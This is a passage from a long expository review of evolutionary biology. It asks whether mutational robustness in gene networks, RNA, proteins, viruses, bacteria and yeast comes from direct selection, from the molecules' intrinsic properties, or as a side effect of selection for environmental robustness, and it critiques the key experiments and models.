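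Dayarian, Chaves and colleagues (2009), in *Shape, Size, and Robustness*, analysed the same network and found that mutational robustness depends on the shape of the working region as well as its volume, so the 0.5% does not measure it directly. A strip ten units long and a tenth of a unit wide has the same area as a one-unit square, but every point on the strip is within a twentieth of a unit of an edge.

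The model also doesn't show that robustness is a byproduct of the function, because selection may have shaped the fly's wiring. Testing this requires comparing the wiring with alternatives. *Robustness under Functional Constraint* made this comparison for another fly network, which switches genes on in sequence as nerve cells develop. Among the networks that can produce the same sequence, the fly's own was one of the most robust, both to changes in its parameters and to noise. A minimal network with fewer links could also produce the sequence, but it was much more fragile. The basic function therefore doesn't require the extra links, so something else must explain them. One possible explanation is selection for robustness. Another is the congruent hypothesis, since the links also protect against noise.

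### Robust and fragile networks with the same function

Stefano Ciliberti, Olivier Martin and Andreas Wagner made the comparison on a much larger scale in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*. They used a version of Wagner's model in which a network has to get from a given starting state to a given final state. With 20 genes and 200 links, only about one random network in 200 million does this.

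In a sample of 10,000 working networks with 20 genes, robustness varied almost 300-fold. The most robust network kept its function after 98% of single changes to its links, and the least robust after only 0.33%. On de Visser and colleagues' map, the plateau has both very wide and very narrow parts. A network's function is therefore a poor guide to its robustness. Nearly all the working networks were also connected to one another through single changes that preserved the function, so a population that starts with a fragile network can reach a robust one gradually.

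Ciliberti and co-workers then calculated how robust a large population would become if selection only removed networks that failed. The larger the network, the further the population's robustness rose above the random average. With 40 genes, the population was about three times as robust as that average. Since no network can withstand more than 100% of mutations, the random average at that size cannot be much above a third.

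Siegal and Bergman's random networks, which withstood 73% of mutations, seem to contradict this. The two models differ in several ways, but the most important difference is probably what the networks had to do. Siegal and Bergman's networks could settle on any stable state, and a mutation counted as harmless if they still did, whereas Ciliberti's networks had to reach one particular state. There are fewer ways to meet a more specific requirement, so networks that meet it are less robust before any selection for robustness.

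Kikuchi (2024), in *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness*, compared random and evolved networks of equal fitness. Each network has 40 genes and 120 links. One gene receives a signal, another produces the output, and fitness is the difference between the output with a full signal and the output without one. Ordinary random sampling would rarely find very fit networks, so Kikuchi used a method from statistical physics that samples the whole range of fitness and is equally likely to pick any network at a given level. The evolved networks came from populations of 1,000, in which half the networks survived each generation and left one mutated copy each. The populations evolved for a million generations, long enough to rule out a temporary effect of the starting population.

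Kikuchi counted a link as essential if removing it pushed fitness below 0.5. Some random networks with a fitness of about 0.9 had very many essential links, and in the most fragile network, 109 of the 120 links were essential. The evolved networks with the same fitness had far fewer.

Evolution's effect on robustness depended on how a network responded to the signal. Some networks respond reversibly, so the output falls along the same path by which it rose. These had few essential links even in the random sample, so much of their robustness was intrinsic. Others act as one-way switches, whose output stays high after the signal has gone. Many of these were fragile in the random sample. One-way switches made up most of the random networks at high fitness but were rare in the evolved populations. Selection for robustness had thus influenced which of the equally fit phenotypes evolved.

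Kikuchi found only 42 one-way switches with no essential link. In 39 of them, the input and output genes activated themselves and each other, and other links provided alternative routes if one of these four connections failed. None of the 20 most fragile one-way switches had this arrangement.

Protection against the environment cannot explain the difference, because the model has a constant environment and no noise in gene activity. The intrinsic hypothesis cannot explain it either, because the random networks performed the task equally well. That leaves the adaptive hypothesis, at least for this model. Mutations are very common in it, with 500 mutated copies in every generation, so selection for robustness has an unusually good chance of having an effect.

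The same comparison is harder to make for living cells. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, a perspective article from January 2026, notes that biologists have proposed many ways in which real gene networks differ from random ones but still lack a full account of how these differences make phenotypes robust.

### RNA and proteins

*Natural protein structures have evolved exceptional robustness to mutations*, a 2025 preprint, uses computer-predicted structures to compare natural and random sequences by their mutational profiles. A sequence's profile is the range of structures that single mutations produce. In RNA, functional and random sequences have similar profiles and are both highly robust, so most of functional RNA's robustness apparently comes from the way RNA folds. Selection may still have added something, because similar profiles are compatible with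 a modest gain like the one in van Nimwegen and colleagues' simulation, where the share of mutations that were neutral rose from 22% to 29%.

Proteins gave a different result. The preprint used ESMFold, an AI program that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Natural proteins kept their predicted structure much better than random sequences did. Many de novo proteins, whose genes arose from DNA that had not coded for a protein, were about as fragile as random sequences. The preprint interprets the difference as a sign of an evolutionary drive towards robustness.

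Natural proteins seem to have gained robustness as they evolved, but selection need not have favoured it for its own sake. The main difficulty is choosing a baseline for comparison. Yang's *The Emergence of Novel Versus Known Three-Dimensional Structures from Random Sequences* describes the common view that a random sequence as long as a typical compact protein is unlikely to fold. If so, using random sequences as the baseline means comparing proteins that fold with sequences that mostly do not, and a sequence without a stable structure has little to preserve when it mutates.

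Selection for stable folding could produce much of the difference by itself. Suppose a protein stays folded as long as its stability is above zero, and a mutation lowers its stability by anything from 0 to 4 units, with all amounts equally likely. A protein with 1 unit of stability then survives a quarter of mutations, and one with 3 units survives three quarters. Bloom and colleagues' more robust enzymes also resisted heat better, which is consistent with this model. Selection might favour the extra stability because it makes the protein work better or last longer in the cell, and robustness to mutation would follow.

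The fragility of de novo proteins fits either explanation. They are young, so they have had less time to gain stability or robustness. Fragile proteins may also tend to disappear, so that the surviving old ones are mostly those that were robust from early on.

A better baseline would be random sequences selected only for stability, which may not be hard to produce. The forum post *Maybe evolution of protein folds is.... easy* reproduces the abstract of a paper on the Protein Fold Evolution Simulator, a program that mutates random sequences and selects for stable folds. Compact, stable structures evolved after a realistic number of changes, and about half resembled simple natural folds. If such proteins were as robust as natural ones, selection for stability would be enough to explain natural proteins' robustness. But the simulation would have to follow one sequence at a time, because selection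 in a large population would also favour robustness.

Another problem is that ESMFold predicts structures rather than measuring them. According to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, computational biologist Martin Steinegger and his team found that the first version of ESMFold was not especially good at unusual proteins. Random sequences are highly unusual. Because ESMFold was trained on natural proteins, it may also predict the usual structure of a protein family for a mutated member that would no longer fold, which would make natural proteins look too robust.

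Laboratory measurements avoid this problem, and recent ones suggest that folding is tolerant by nature. Albert Escobedo and co-workers changed the cores and surfaces of an SH3 domain, a small unit found in many proteins, and measured which variants stayed stable. In *One billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* (2025), Escobedo likens protein structure to Lego, not Jenga, because changing one brick rarely threatens the whole. In its announcement of the result, the Wellcome Sanger Institute says the laws of folding create a "vast, forgiving landscape" for natural selection. This supports the intrinsic hypothesis, but SH3 domains have been evolving for about a billion years, so a stable natural domain may be unusually tolerant of changes.

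### A spare copy of a gene

Robustness can also appear in a single step, when a mutation duplicates a gene. The organism then has a spare copy, whether or not selection has ever favoured robustness. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* used a fluorescent protein to measure how much protection a spare copy gives and how long that protection lasts.

The researchers gave *E. coli* either two working copies of the gene or one working copy and one disabled copy, so the two groups differed only in whether the second copy worked. In each of five rounds, they introduced about two amino-acid changes per gene and kept the brightest cells.

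After the first round of mutation, 41% of cells with two copies still glowed, compared with 26% of those with one. The 41% is slightly below the 45% (1 − 0.74²) expected if the copies fail independently. In the second round, the figures were 36% and 18%.

The protection wore off because mutations inactivated the spare copies. After one round, 38% of the cells that had started with two working copies had an inactive one, and after four rounds 81% did. If each working copy still had a 26% chance of surviving mutation, and 81% of cells had one working copy while the rest had two, about 30% of cells would keep the function, barely more than the 26% expected with no spare copies.

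Selection does little to prevent this decay. If a mutation disables one copy, the function is lost only if a later mutation disables the other. The advantage of keeping a spare purely as insurance is therefore about as small as the rate of such mutations, the same obstacle Wright saw for Fisher's modifiers. A duplicate can last if it is useful in another way. Cells with two copies were about one and a half times as bright, and the general-reader digest of *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* suggests that duplicated genes may be common because they increase protein production. Redundancy would then be a by-product of selection for the amount of protein, much like the surplus of enzyme that makes mutations recessive.

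From the third round on, robustness also rose in the bacteria with only one working copy. It did not rise in populations mutated without selection for fluorescence, so selection was necessary. The researchers selected for fluorescence, but variants also had to survive a new set of mutations in every round. The increase could therefore be a side effect of better proteins or result from selection for robustness itself.

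Duplicate genes do not seem to be the main reason yeast tolerates so many gene knockouts. Siegal and Bergman cite a 2000 analysis in which Andreas Wagner compared the sequences and activity of yeast genes and concluded that interactions between unrelated genes are responsible. Wagner thought that stabilising selection had produced these interactions. Siegal and Bergman object that there was no direct evidence for this and that the need for stable development could have had the same effect. Researchers would have to compare yeast's gene network with random networks that can also keep a cell alive to settle the matter.

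## Does protection against the environment also protect against mutation?

The congruent hypothesis relies on selection for environmental robustness, which can be much stronger than direct selection for mutational robustness. De Visser and colleagues cite figures that put the variance added by new mutations each generation at 0.1% to 1% of the variance caused by the environment. If fitness falls with the square of a trait's distance from its best value, the average loss is proportional to the variance. Within one generation, a mechanism that reduces environmental variance by 1% then helps at least as much as one that cancels the effect of every new mutation.

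This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because offspring inherit mutations but not the effects of a cold spring. If a typical mutation lasts 50 generations before selection removes it, the population carries about 50 generations' worth of mutational variance at once, which is 5% to 50% of the environmental variance. The environmental variance is then still larger, but by a factor of 2 to 20 rather than a hundred or more.

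The hypothesis also requires both kinds of disturbance to act through the same machinery. Haldane's surplus enzyme meets this condition because it can compensate for either a cold day or a faulty gene copy. A nest does not, because it protects against cold but not against a faulty gene. A correlation between the two kinds of robustness is evidence of shared machinery, but it does not show which kind selection favoured. The correlation can also arise without shared machinery, if some traits depend on fewer genes than others or have been under stronger selection for both kinds of robustness.

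### RNA that stays folded

RNA is the best-understood case of one mechanism protecting against both the environment and mutation. At body temperature an RNA molecule keeps moving between several folds, and it spends most of its time in the most stable ones. Ancel and Fontana (2000), in *Plasticity, Evolvability, and Modularity in RNA*, simulated a population of RNA molecules that evolved towards a target shape at constant temperature. Each fold contributed to a molecule's fitness in proportion to the time the molecule spent in it, so selection favoured molecules that stayed in one good fold. Mutations also became much less likely to change the shape of these molecules, although the model did not reward that.

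The reason is that the folds a molecule visits through thermal motion resemble the folds that its single mutants settle into. Ancel and Fontana named this resemblance plastogenetic congruence. Suppose a molecule has two folds, A and B, and A is more stable by 1 kilocalorie per mole. At 37 °C the molecule spends about 5 times as long in A as in B (exp(1/0.616)), which is 84% of its time. If the gap is 3 kilocalories, the ratio is about 130 and the molecule spends 99% of its time in A. Now suppose a mutation changes the gap by between −2 and +2 kilocalories, with all values equally likely. A quarter of mutations would make B the more stable fold in the first molecule, but none would in the second.

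*The Boltzmann distributions of molecular structures predict likely changes through random mutations* gives the general condition, which is that a mutation changes the energy of each fold only slightly. The most stable fold after the mutation must then have been relatively stable before it. This relationship holds on average across all sequences that share a shape, and in a simple model of proteins. *Insertions and deletions in the RNA sequence–structure map* reports the same relationship for mutations that add or remove a base, in all but one of the shapes tested. In the simulations in *Degeneracy and genetic assimilation in RNA evolution*, heating a molecule had almost the same effect as mutating a few of its bases.

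A large population can also become robust by drifting over a neutral network, so Ancel and Fontana needed to distinguish the effects of drift from those of selection for thermal stability. They compared three sets of sequences with the same most stable shape: a random sample, sequences that had evolved on a neutral network, and sequences that had evolved under thermal motion. The sets differed most clearly in modularity, the extent to which part of a shape keeps its form when it is moved into another sequence. The shape was extremely modular in the third set and not at all modular in the random sample. Selection for thermal stability had therefore changed the molecules in a way that neither their shape nor drift explains, though modularity is only indirect evidence about mutational robustness.

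Robustness eventually halted evolution in the simulation. Most mutants had the same shape as their parents, so the population stopped finding shapes closer to the target. *Degeneracy and genetic assimilation in RNA evolution* objects that no molecule could fully satisfy the simulation's fitness function. This objection is a reason to doubt the halt, but not the congruence, which Ancel and Fontana found to be a general property of RNA folding.

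### MicroRNAs

We can use natural RNA to test whether this happened outside a computer. MicroRNAs are molecules of about 22 bases that reduce the output of other genes. Cells cut them from longer precursors that fold into a hairpin. Shu, Bo and colleagues (2007) used a folding program to predict the shapes of 1,082 precursors from six animal species, and of every mutant that differs from one of them by a single base (*In silico genetic robustness analysis of microRNA secondary structures*). For each precursor they also generated 1,000 random sequences that fold into a similar hairpin.

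73% of the precursors were significantly more robust to mutation than these sequences. The team measured environmental robustness by free energy, and 84% were significantly more stable. The hairpin shape alone therefore explains neither result. Because 61% were significantly more robust on both measures, Shu and colleagues concluded that mutational robustness had probably evolved as a side effect of thermal stability.

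The 61% is weak evidence of a link, because 0.727 × 0.835, or 61%, of precursors would have both properties by chance if the two were unrelated. The correlation between the two scores is more informative. It is 0.40, which means that one score accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. The pattern across species does not support the hypothesis either. Roundworm precursors were the most likely to resist mutation (83%), but only 66% of them were unusually stable, while 73% of human precursors resisted mutation and 96% were unusually stable.

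At about the same time, Elhanan Borenstein and Eytan Ruppin also found that microRNA precursors resist mutation better than random sequences with a similar hairpin. But most of the precursors' advantage in stability vanished when they compared them with sequences that a program had designed to fold into the hairpin, so, unlike Shu and colleagues, they inferred direct selection for mutational robustness. Shu's team attributes the disagreement to the choice of reference sequences. Both teams used reference sequences similar in shape to the precursors, so a technical detail in how these were constructed was enough to favour one hypothesis over another.

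Free energy is also an imperfect measure of environmental robustness, because a molecule can have two very stable folds and keep switching between them. *Describing the structural robustness landscape of bacterial small RNAs* therefore measured the variety of a molecule's folds separately from its sensitivity to the environment. The bacterial RNAs, as a group, were not unusually robust to the environment or to mutation, and they switched between more folds than artificial sequences did. Perhaps some of them need to change shape to function, in which case selection would not favour a single stable fold.

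### Yeast strains with a missing gene

Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, looked in whole cells for machinery that protects against both environmental change and mutation. He analysed 4,656 yeast strains, each missing one gene that yeast can survive without. He measured environmental robustness by counting the conditions in which a strain grew poorly. He measured mutational robustness by the share of second mutations that killed or weakened the strain even though the cell could tolerate either mutation alone.

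Strains that coped badly with environmental disturbances also tended to cope badly with mutations, with a correlation of 0.39. This is moderate, but the correlation was hardly higher between two sets of environmental tests (0.39) or two sets of mutational tests (0.41), so experimental error probably hides part of the link. Some of the environments contained drugs, which can disable a protein much as a mutation does, but the correlation was still 0.34 when those environments were excluded. Strains with low robustness of either kind also varied more in cell shape, even between genetically identical cells in the same conditions.

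Lehner argues that genes that protect against many mutations most likely evolved to protect against the environment and noise. The correlation fits this, but part of it may arise because losing an important gene leaves a cell in poor health, which makes it less able to cope with almost anything.

The mutational measure is also one-sided, because it counts only the combinations that are worse than expected. If losing a gene made 50 mutations more harmful and 50 others milder, the gene would still look like a buffer. This could really happen, since the DNA-packaging protein HTZ1 alters the effects of many mutations in yeast without reducing them overall.

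### Viruses selected for heat resistance

An experiment can avoid the problem of direction by selecting for one kind of robustness and then measuring the other. In 2010 Pilar Domingo-Calap and co-workers exposed populations of Qβ, an RNA virus that infects bacteria, to periodic heat pulses until heat-resistant viruses evolved. These viruses withstood random mutations better than control viruses did, according to Butković, González and colleagues (2020) in *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche*.

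This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, because the researchers selected for heat resistance and mutational robustness increased too. However, they used a chemical to produce the mutations, and a sturdier virus particle might shield its RNA from that chemical. The heat-resistant viruses would then have had fewer mutations, rather than tolerating them better. Counting the mutations in both groups would show whether this happened.

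Butković and colleagues studied the reverse case, a virus that adapted to one set of conditions and became less robust. They compared two strains of turnip mosaic virus in thale cress. The first came from a calla lily and infected thale cress poorly. The second descended from it through 12 rounds of infection in thale cress. The team scored each strain from 0 to 12, with higher scores when more plants fell ill and when they fell ill sooner. The original strain scored 1.17 and the adapted one 7.33.

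After treatment with a mutagen, the adapted strain's score fell highly significantly, to 1.33. The original strain's score fell to 0.33, but not significantly. Across four temperature regimes, two constant and two with daily changes, the adapted strain's performance varied significantly and the original strain's did not. The variance between regimes was 72% higher in the adapted strain. Butković and colleagues concluded that adaptation had reduced both mutational and environmental robustness, as the congruent hypothesis predicts.

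The original strain's low starting score makes this hard to accept. The mutagen reduced that score by 71%, not far from the 82% drop in the adapted strain. With only 12 plants per group and few infections to begin with, the experiment could hardly have detected a loss in the original strain. The same applies to temperature, because a virus that barely infects a plant can't get much worse. Even after mutation, the adapted strain was four times as successful as the original. A fairer comparison would use two strains that infect the plant equally well but differ in heat resistance.

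### A more varied diet

Changes in food are also environmental disturbances, but for them the expected link did not appear. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* used computer models of the complete metabolism of 459 bacterial strains and 30 fungi. If congruence applied, organisms that can live on many carbon sources should also tolerate losing more reactions.

The measure of fragility was the probability that random mutations stop a cell from growing. A cell stops growing if it loses an essential reaction, or if it loses every member of a set of reactions that can replace one another. Losses of the second kind are so rare that the probability is close to

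m₁ × p,

where m₁ is the number of essential reactions and p is the chance that mutation disables any one reaction. With about 290 essential reactions and p set at one in 10,000, it is 2.9%.

Within each group of organisms, this probability was not correlated with the number of usable carbon sources. Most of the *E. coli* models had practically the same value, 2.87%, although some could grow on 167 carbon sources and others on 186. More than half of the *Salmonella* models shared a value of 2.61%, although their number of usable sources ranged from 143 to 168.

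The models also show why. Each additional carbon source came with only about three more reactions, and most of these just carry the substance into the cell. Most of the essential reactions make amino acids. A bacterium that can import one more sugar is no better at making an amino acid when it lacks the enzyme for it.

So protection against a change of diet and protection against mutation mostly rely on different mechanisms, and the hypothesis does not apply. But the models cannot test its other versions, because they leave out heat and molecular noise and treat each reaction as either working or not. They cannot show the benefit of Haldane's surplus enzyme, which matters only when a cell has less of an enzyme than usual.

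### Hsp90

The most famous evidence for congruence concerns Hsp90, a chaperone that cells rely on after a heat shock, when other proteins start to lose their shape. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that some fruit flies developed abnormalities when a drug or a mutation in the Hsp90 gene impaired the protein. The abnormalities could affect almost any part of the adult body. Their type depended on the strain, so inherited differences between the flies had to be involved. After selective breeding, the abnormalities appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90.

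Rutherford and Lindquist concluded that the flies already carried the responsible gene variants and that Hsp90 had hidden their effects. A 2002 study of thale cress found the same kind of hidden variation. On this reading, Hsp90 evolved to protect proteins from heat and happens to protect them from the effects of mutations too, because a protein that folds badly needs the same help whatever the cause.

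De Visser and colleagues point out that heat-shock proteins often have vital functions in unstressed cells. Selection may therefore have favoured Hsp90 for these functions, and its protection against environmental disturbance or mutation could be a by-product. A mechanism whose only use is as a buffer would be much better evidence that selection favoured robustness itself, especially if maintaining the mechanism otherwise reduced fitness.

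A more serious problem is that past selection has filtered the variants in any natural population. Suppose that working Hsp90 completely hides the effects of 50 out of 100 new mutations, each of which would otherwise do one unit of harm. The other 50 each do one unit of harm only when Hsp90 works. The total harm is 50 units whether or not Hsp90 works, so Hsp90 gives no protection on average. But selection acts while Hsp90 is working, so it removes the 50 mutations that do harm then and leaves the hidden ones. A researcher who then disables Hsp90 sees the harm rise from 0 to 50 units and concludes that Hsp90 is a powerful buffer.

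In this example, disabling Hsp90 replaces one set of 50 genes that affect the trait with another set of 50, so the number of genes affecting it does not increase. Hermisson and Wagner object to Waddington's heat-shock experiments on the same grounds. The release of hidden variation cannot settle the question in either case.

Some of the variation may instead be new. In 2010 Valeria Specchia and co-workers reported that Hsp90 helps keep mobile pieces of DNA inactive in fruit flies. When Hsp90 fails, these pieces can move around the genome and cause mutations.

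As with HTZ1, new mutations provide a more informative test than natural variants. In 2016 Kerry Geiler-Samerotte, Mark Siegal and co-workers measured the shapes of yeast cells with normal and with impaired Hsp90. Hsp90 tended to reduce the effects of natural variants, as in the earlier work, but it tended to increase the effects of spontaneous mutations that had accumulated under much weaker selection. They concluded that Hsp90 only appears to make yeast more robust to mutation, because variants whose effects it hides are more likely to survive selection. The study covers only cell shape in one species, so Hsp90 may still buffer new mutations in other traits or in flies, but hidden variation alone is no longer sufficient evidence that it does.

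There is better evidence that the bacterial chaperone GroEL protects against mutation. De Visser and colleagues cite an experiment in which *E. coli* strains that had accumulated harmful mutations in the laboratory recovered fitness when they produced extra GroEL. Selection had had little opportunity to filter these mutations, so the objection to the Hsp90 experiments is much weaker here. However, these bacteria had an unusually large amount of GroEL, and the normal amount may compensate for mutations to a lesser degree.

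A chaperone can protect against some kinds of environmental disturbance but not others. Rutherford found that the chaperone Hsp90 protects fly bristles and wing veins from external conditions but does not reduce random differences between the left and right sides of the body, a common measure of developmental noise. If protection against external conditions does not always extend to noise, there is little reason to assume it always extends to mutation.

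### Noise inside the cell

Noise is the most constant environmental disturbance because it affects a cell even when its surroundings don't change. Proulx and colleagues found that yeast genes whose protein levels vary more between cells also have RNA levels that are less robust to environmental and genetic change. Two modelling studies from 2026 examine whether selection against noise could produce this link.

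*How Is Gene-Regulatory Evolution Affected by Cell-to-Cell Variability?* (Estrella Dzib and Holehouse, 2026) adds noise to Wagner's model of gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off until they reach a stable state. In each individual, a random positive factor with an average of 1 multiplies the strength of every link. Offspring inherit the links but not the random factors. Selection favours networks that end up close to a target pattern of active and inactive genes.

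Robustness to mutation rose even without noise. Protection against the environment cannot explain this rise, which presumably came from the loss of mutated offspring, as in other versions of the model. With noise, the networks' average phenotype became still more resistant to mutation, but the gain levelled off once the standard deviation of the random factors reached about 2, twice their average. Fitness was lower in the noisier populations, so the additional robustness did not fully make up for the noise.

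The extra robustness came from networks in which more of the links push towards the target. Suppose a gene that should be on receives 0.5 from one active gene and −0.2 from another. The total is 0.3, so the gene is on, but it switches off if noise multiplies the second link by a factor more than 2.5 times the first link's. If the second link is +0.2 instead, multiplying the links by positive factors can't switch the gene off. The gene also stays on if a mutation turns the 0.5 into −0.1, because the total is still 0.1, whereas with the original −0.2 it would switch off. Selection against noise thus favours links that also happen to limit the damage from mutations.

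The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse tested all the evolved networks at the same moderate noise level. Networks from the noiseless runs had not been exposed to noise before, so the test probably makes networks from noisy runs look better. One of the four measures was how much mutations raise the risk that a network never settles, and the improvement on it was greatest at low noise.

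*Global geometry of the genotype—phenotype map* (Ikeda, Kaneko and Hatakeyama, 2026) studies a simpler system, small enough to examine every genotype. A phenotype is a setting of six elements, each +1 or −1, and a genotype is a setting of the 15 links between them, also each +1 or −1. This gives 64 phenotypes and 32,768 genotypes. A genotype can produce any phenotype but is more likely to produce those that fit its links. More noise makes the others more likely. Penetrance here is the probability that a genotype produces its most likely phenotype. Fitness is the probability that three of the six elements match a target pattern.

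Genotypes with high penetrance lay deep inside the region of well-adapted genotypes, where mutations do little harm, while those with low penetrance lay mostly near its edge. When noise is weak, nearly every genotype in the region produces the right pattern almost all the time, so all are about equally fit and selection barely favours the robust ones. When noise is strong, genotypes near the edge produce the right pattern only about half the time, so selection favours genotypes in the interior and mutational robustness rises.

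This is an unusually clear demonstration of congruence because the simulation follows one genotype at a time. In the long run, the time it spends on a genotype depends only on that genotype's own fitness, not on the fitness of its mutants. Mutational robustness therefore brings no advantage of its own, and any increase in it must be a side effect of selection against noise. The model assumes that the same links determine the response to both noise and mutation, and it does not establish how common this is in cells.

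Even strong noise does not guarantee robustness if the best phenotype keeps changing. Ikeda and colleagues switched the target back and forth between two patterns. More frequent switching led to genotypes with lower penetrance and mutational robustness. Genotypes near the edge of the region that produces one pattern are only a few mutations away from the region that produces the other, so they can adapt quickly after each switch. In a larger system with 20 elements, genotypes evolved under strong noise also took longer to adapt to a new target than those evolved under weak noise.

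*The variability of evolvability* reported the opposite for its simulated gene networks, which became more robust to mutation in a changing environment. The two models differ in many ways, and competition between lineages may be one of the differences that matter, since Ikeda and colleagues' simulation leaves it out. A variable environment can raise or lower mutational robustness, depending on the kind of variation. Fluctuations around one best phenotype favour genotypes that always produce it, while a best phenotype that keeps changing can favour genotypes whose phenotypes are easily changed by mutation.

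## Do populations become more robust as they adapt?

Evolution experiments with microbes can show whether robustness increases as populations adapt, when nobody is selecting for it. Researchers freeze samples of the ancestor as the reference state, then revive them years later to test whether the same mutations do less harm in its descendants than in the ancestor.

The longest record comes from Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*, in which 12 populations from one ancestor have grown in the same glucose medium for more than 75,000 generations. By generation 50,000 their fitness had typically risen by about 70%.

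To compare an ancestor with its descendants, biologists use the distribution of fitness effects, which gives the share of possible mutations that change fitness by each amount. Most mutations have effects near zero, with a long tail of harmful mutations on one side and a short tail of helpful ones on the other. The average of the distribution is a common measure of robustness, with values closer to zero counting as more robust. When a population is adapting, the harmful tail is a better guide, because the average can fall simply because fewer mutations are helpful. Suppose 5% of mutations in the ancestor raise fitness by 4%, and none do once the population has adapted. The average falls by 0.2 percentage points, although no mutation has become more harmful.

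### Twelve populations of bacteria

Elena and Lenski (2001), in *Epistasis between new mutations and genetic background*, made the first such comparison. They put each of 12 insertion mutations, in which a piece of foreign DNA interrupts a gene, into the ancestor and into a strain that had evolved for 10,000 generations. Each mutant competed against the same strain without the mutation. Three of the 12 mutations had significantly different effects in the two strains, but overall the mutations were not significantly less harmful in the evolved one. With only 12 mutations, the test could have missed a modest gain in robustness.

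Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) later ran a far larger study, *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*. They made more than 100,000 different insertions in each of two sets of strains, disrupting over 78% of the genes. They then grew all the mutants of a strain together for several days and used DNA sequencing to track how common each one was. A mutant's fitness can be estimated from how fast it declines relative to harmless mutants. For example, one that loses 5% per generation falls to half its starting relative frequency in about 14 generations.

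After 50,000 generations, the average effect of an insertion had not changed in any consistent direction. Of the ten evolved strains that gave reliable measurements, two had a significantly higher average than the ancestor and three had a significantly lower one. In one population examined more closely, 20.5% of insertions were harmful in the ancestor, 21.0% after 2,000 generations and 19.6% after 15,000. The share of helpful insertions meanwhile fell from 6.8% to 3.2%. A second population gave similar results.

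The effects of individual mutations changed more than these totals suggest. In each evolved strain, 3% to 6% of mutations had significantly different effects from those in the ancestor, some worse and some milder. The set of essential genes, which a cell cannot lose without dying or growing extremely slowly, also changed. Across the populations, 77 genes became essential in at least one population, and 97 stopped being essential in at least one. Most of the 97 came from a single population that had spare copies of many genes because it had duplicated two stretches of its genome, one of them about 300 genes long. It is reasonable to leave that population out, because one duplication can make dozens of genes dispensable at once. In the other populations, significantly more genes became essential than stopped being essential, so by this measure most of the bacteria became slightly less robust.

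The same genes often changed in several populations, which Couce and colleagues take as a sign of selection. They doubt that selection acted on whether a gene was essential, and think the changes more likely accompanied selection on gene activity or metabolism.

This probably doesn't count much against the adaptive hypothesis for most of the experiment's history. *E. coli* normally acquires about one new mutation per thousand cell divisions. If a fifth of these are harmful, a perfect buffer against them would have an advantage of at most 0.02% and would need about 46,000 generations to rise from 1% of the population to 99%. In a clonal population, the advantage is usually even smaller. Mutations that raise fitness by 3% or more would displace such a buffer long before it could spread.

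Six of the 12 populations provide a stronger test because they evolved mutation rates roughly a hundred times higher, at which the benefit of a buffer could be up to 2%. Insertions were slightly more harmful in these populations than in the others, though the difference was barely significant. Some of these populations also later lowered their mutation rates, which would have reduced the benefit of a buffer.

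### Milder mutations with worse side effects

Most insertions destroy a gene's function, but natural mutations often change a single letter of DNA and leave the protein working, perhaps a little better or worse. Robustness to these smaller changes could evolve differently. *The evolution of robustness and fragility during long-term bacterial adaptation* (2025) examined single-letter mutations in RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, using *E. coli* strains from a 15,000-generation period of adaptation.

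In the fitter strains, harmful mutations did less harm and helpful mutations brought less benefit. Measured only by fitness in their usual environment, these bacteria became more robust. But the mutations' effects on other traits, called pleiotropic effects, became more severe and extended to more traits. The preprint of *The evolution of robustness and fragility during long-term bacterial adaptation* specifies that these worse effects appeared in new environments. Whether the bacteria gained or lost robustness therefore depends on the environment in which they are tested.

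Adaptation also made the bacteria less tolerant of some stresses even without further mutations. Sleight, Wigginton and Lenski (2006), in *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli following long-term evolution*, tested all 12 populations after 20,000 generations at a constant 37 °C. On average, 54% of the evolved bacteria died in each daily cycle of freezing and thawing, compared with 34% of the ancestors. (Prolonged freezing killed both at similar rates.)

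This matters for the congruent hypothesis because, if the same machinery protected *E. coli* from both freeze-thaw and mutation, the evolved strains should have become more sensitive to insertions. On average they did not. As with the earlier bacterial diets, the two kinds of robustness can change separately. But a test of one kind of stress cannot rule out a link through heat or molecular noise.

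### Yeast

The first large study in yeast found that fitter strains were clearly less robust. Johnson, Martsul and colleagues (2019), in *Higher fitness yeast genotypes are less robust to deleterious mutations*, measured the effects of hundreds of insertion mutations in a panel of strains, and many did more harm in the faster-growing ones. They concluded that selection for robustness will tend to conflict with selection for fitness.

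These strains came from a cross between two distantly related yeasts and differed at tens of thousands of places in the genome. None was descended from another, so the study could show that fitness and robustness were linked, but not that robustness declines during adaptation.

Johnson and Desai (2022), in *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, therefore turned to an evolution experiment. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (2021) describes the experiment, in which 205 yeast populations adapted to three environments for about 10,000 generations. None evolved a greatly raised mutation rate, so selection for robustness was probably weak throughout. Johnson and Desai took strains from six time points in each of 12 populations. Six populations had adapted to a rich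 medium at 30 °C and six to a different medium at 37 °C, which is stressful for yeast. They introduced the same 91 insertions into each strain, chosen because they had measurable effects in the earlier study.

At 30 °C the average insertion became more harmful as the yeast adapted. The trend was significant across all the populations together and in four of the six individually, but relative to the gain in fitness it was less than half as steep as in the crossed strains. At 37 °C there was no consistent trend. At 30 °C, 33 of 77 insertions had worse effects in fitter strains and nine had better effects, while at 37 °C, 17 of 74 had worse effects and 13 had better effects.

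The loss of robustness at 30 °C may be larger than measured. Very harmful insertions were more often missing from the data for the later, fitter strains, which makes those strains seem more robust than they are. When Johnson and Desai replaced the missing values with each insertion's average effect, the trend was at least as strong.

They also tested the strains that had adapted to 30 °C in the 37 °C environment, where the average effect of the insertions showed no overall trend. Since the strains and insertions were the same, the loss of robustness depended on the environment, not on their genomes alone. It appeared in the environment to which the strains had adapted. Bacterial RNA polymerase showed the reverse pattern, with mutations becoming milder in the environment of adaptation and more harmful elsewhere.

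### Why fitter strains can be more fragile

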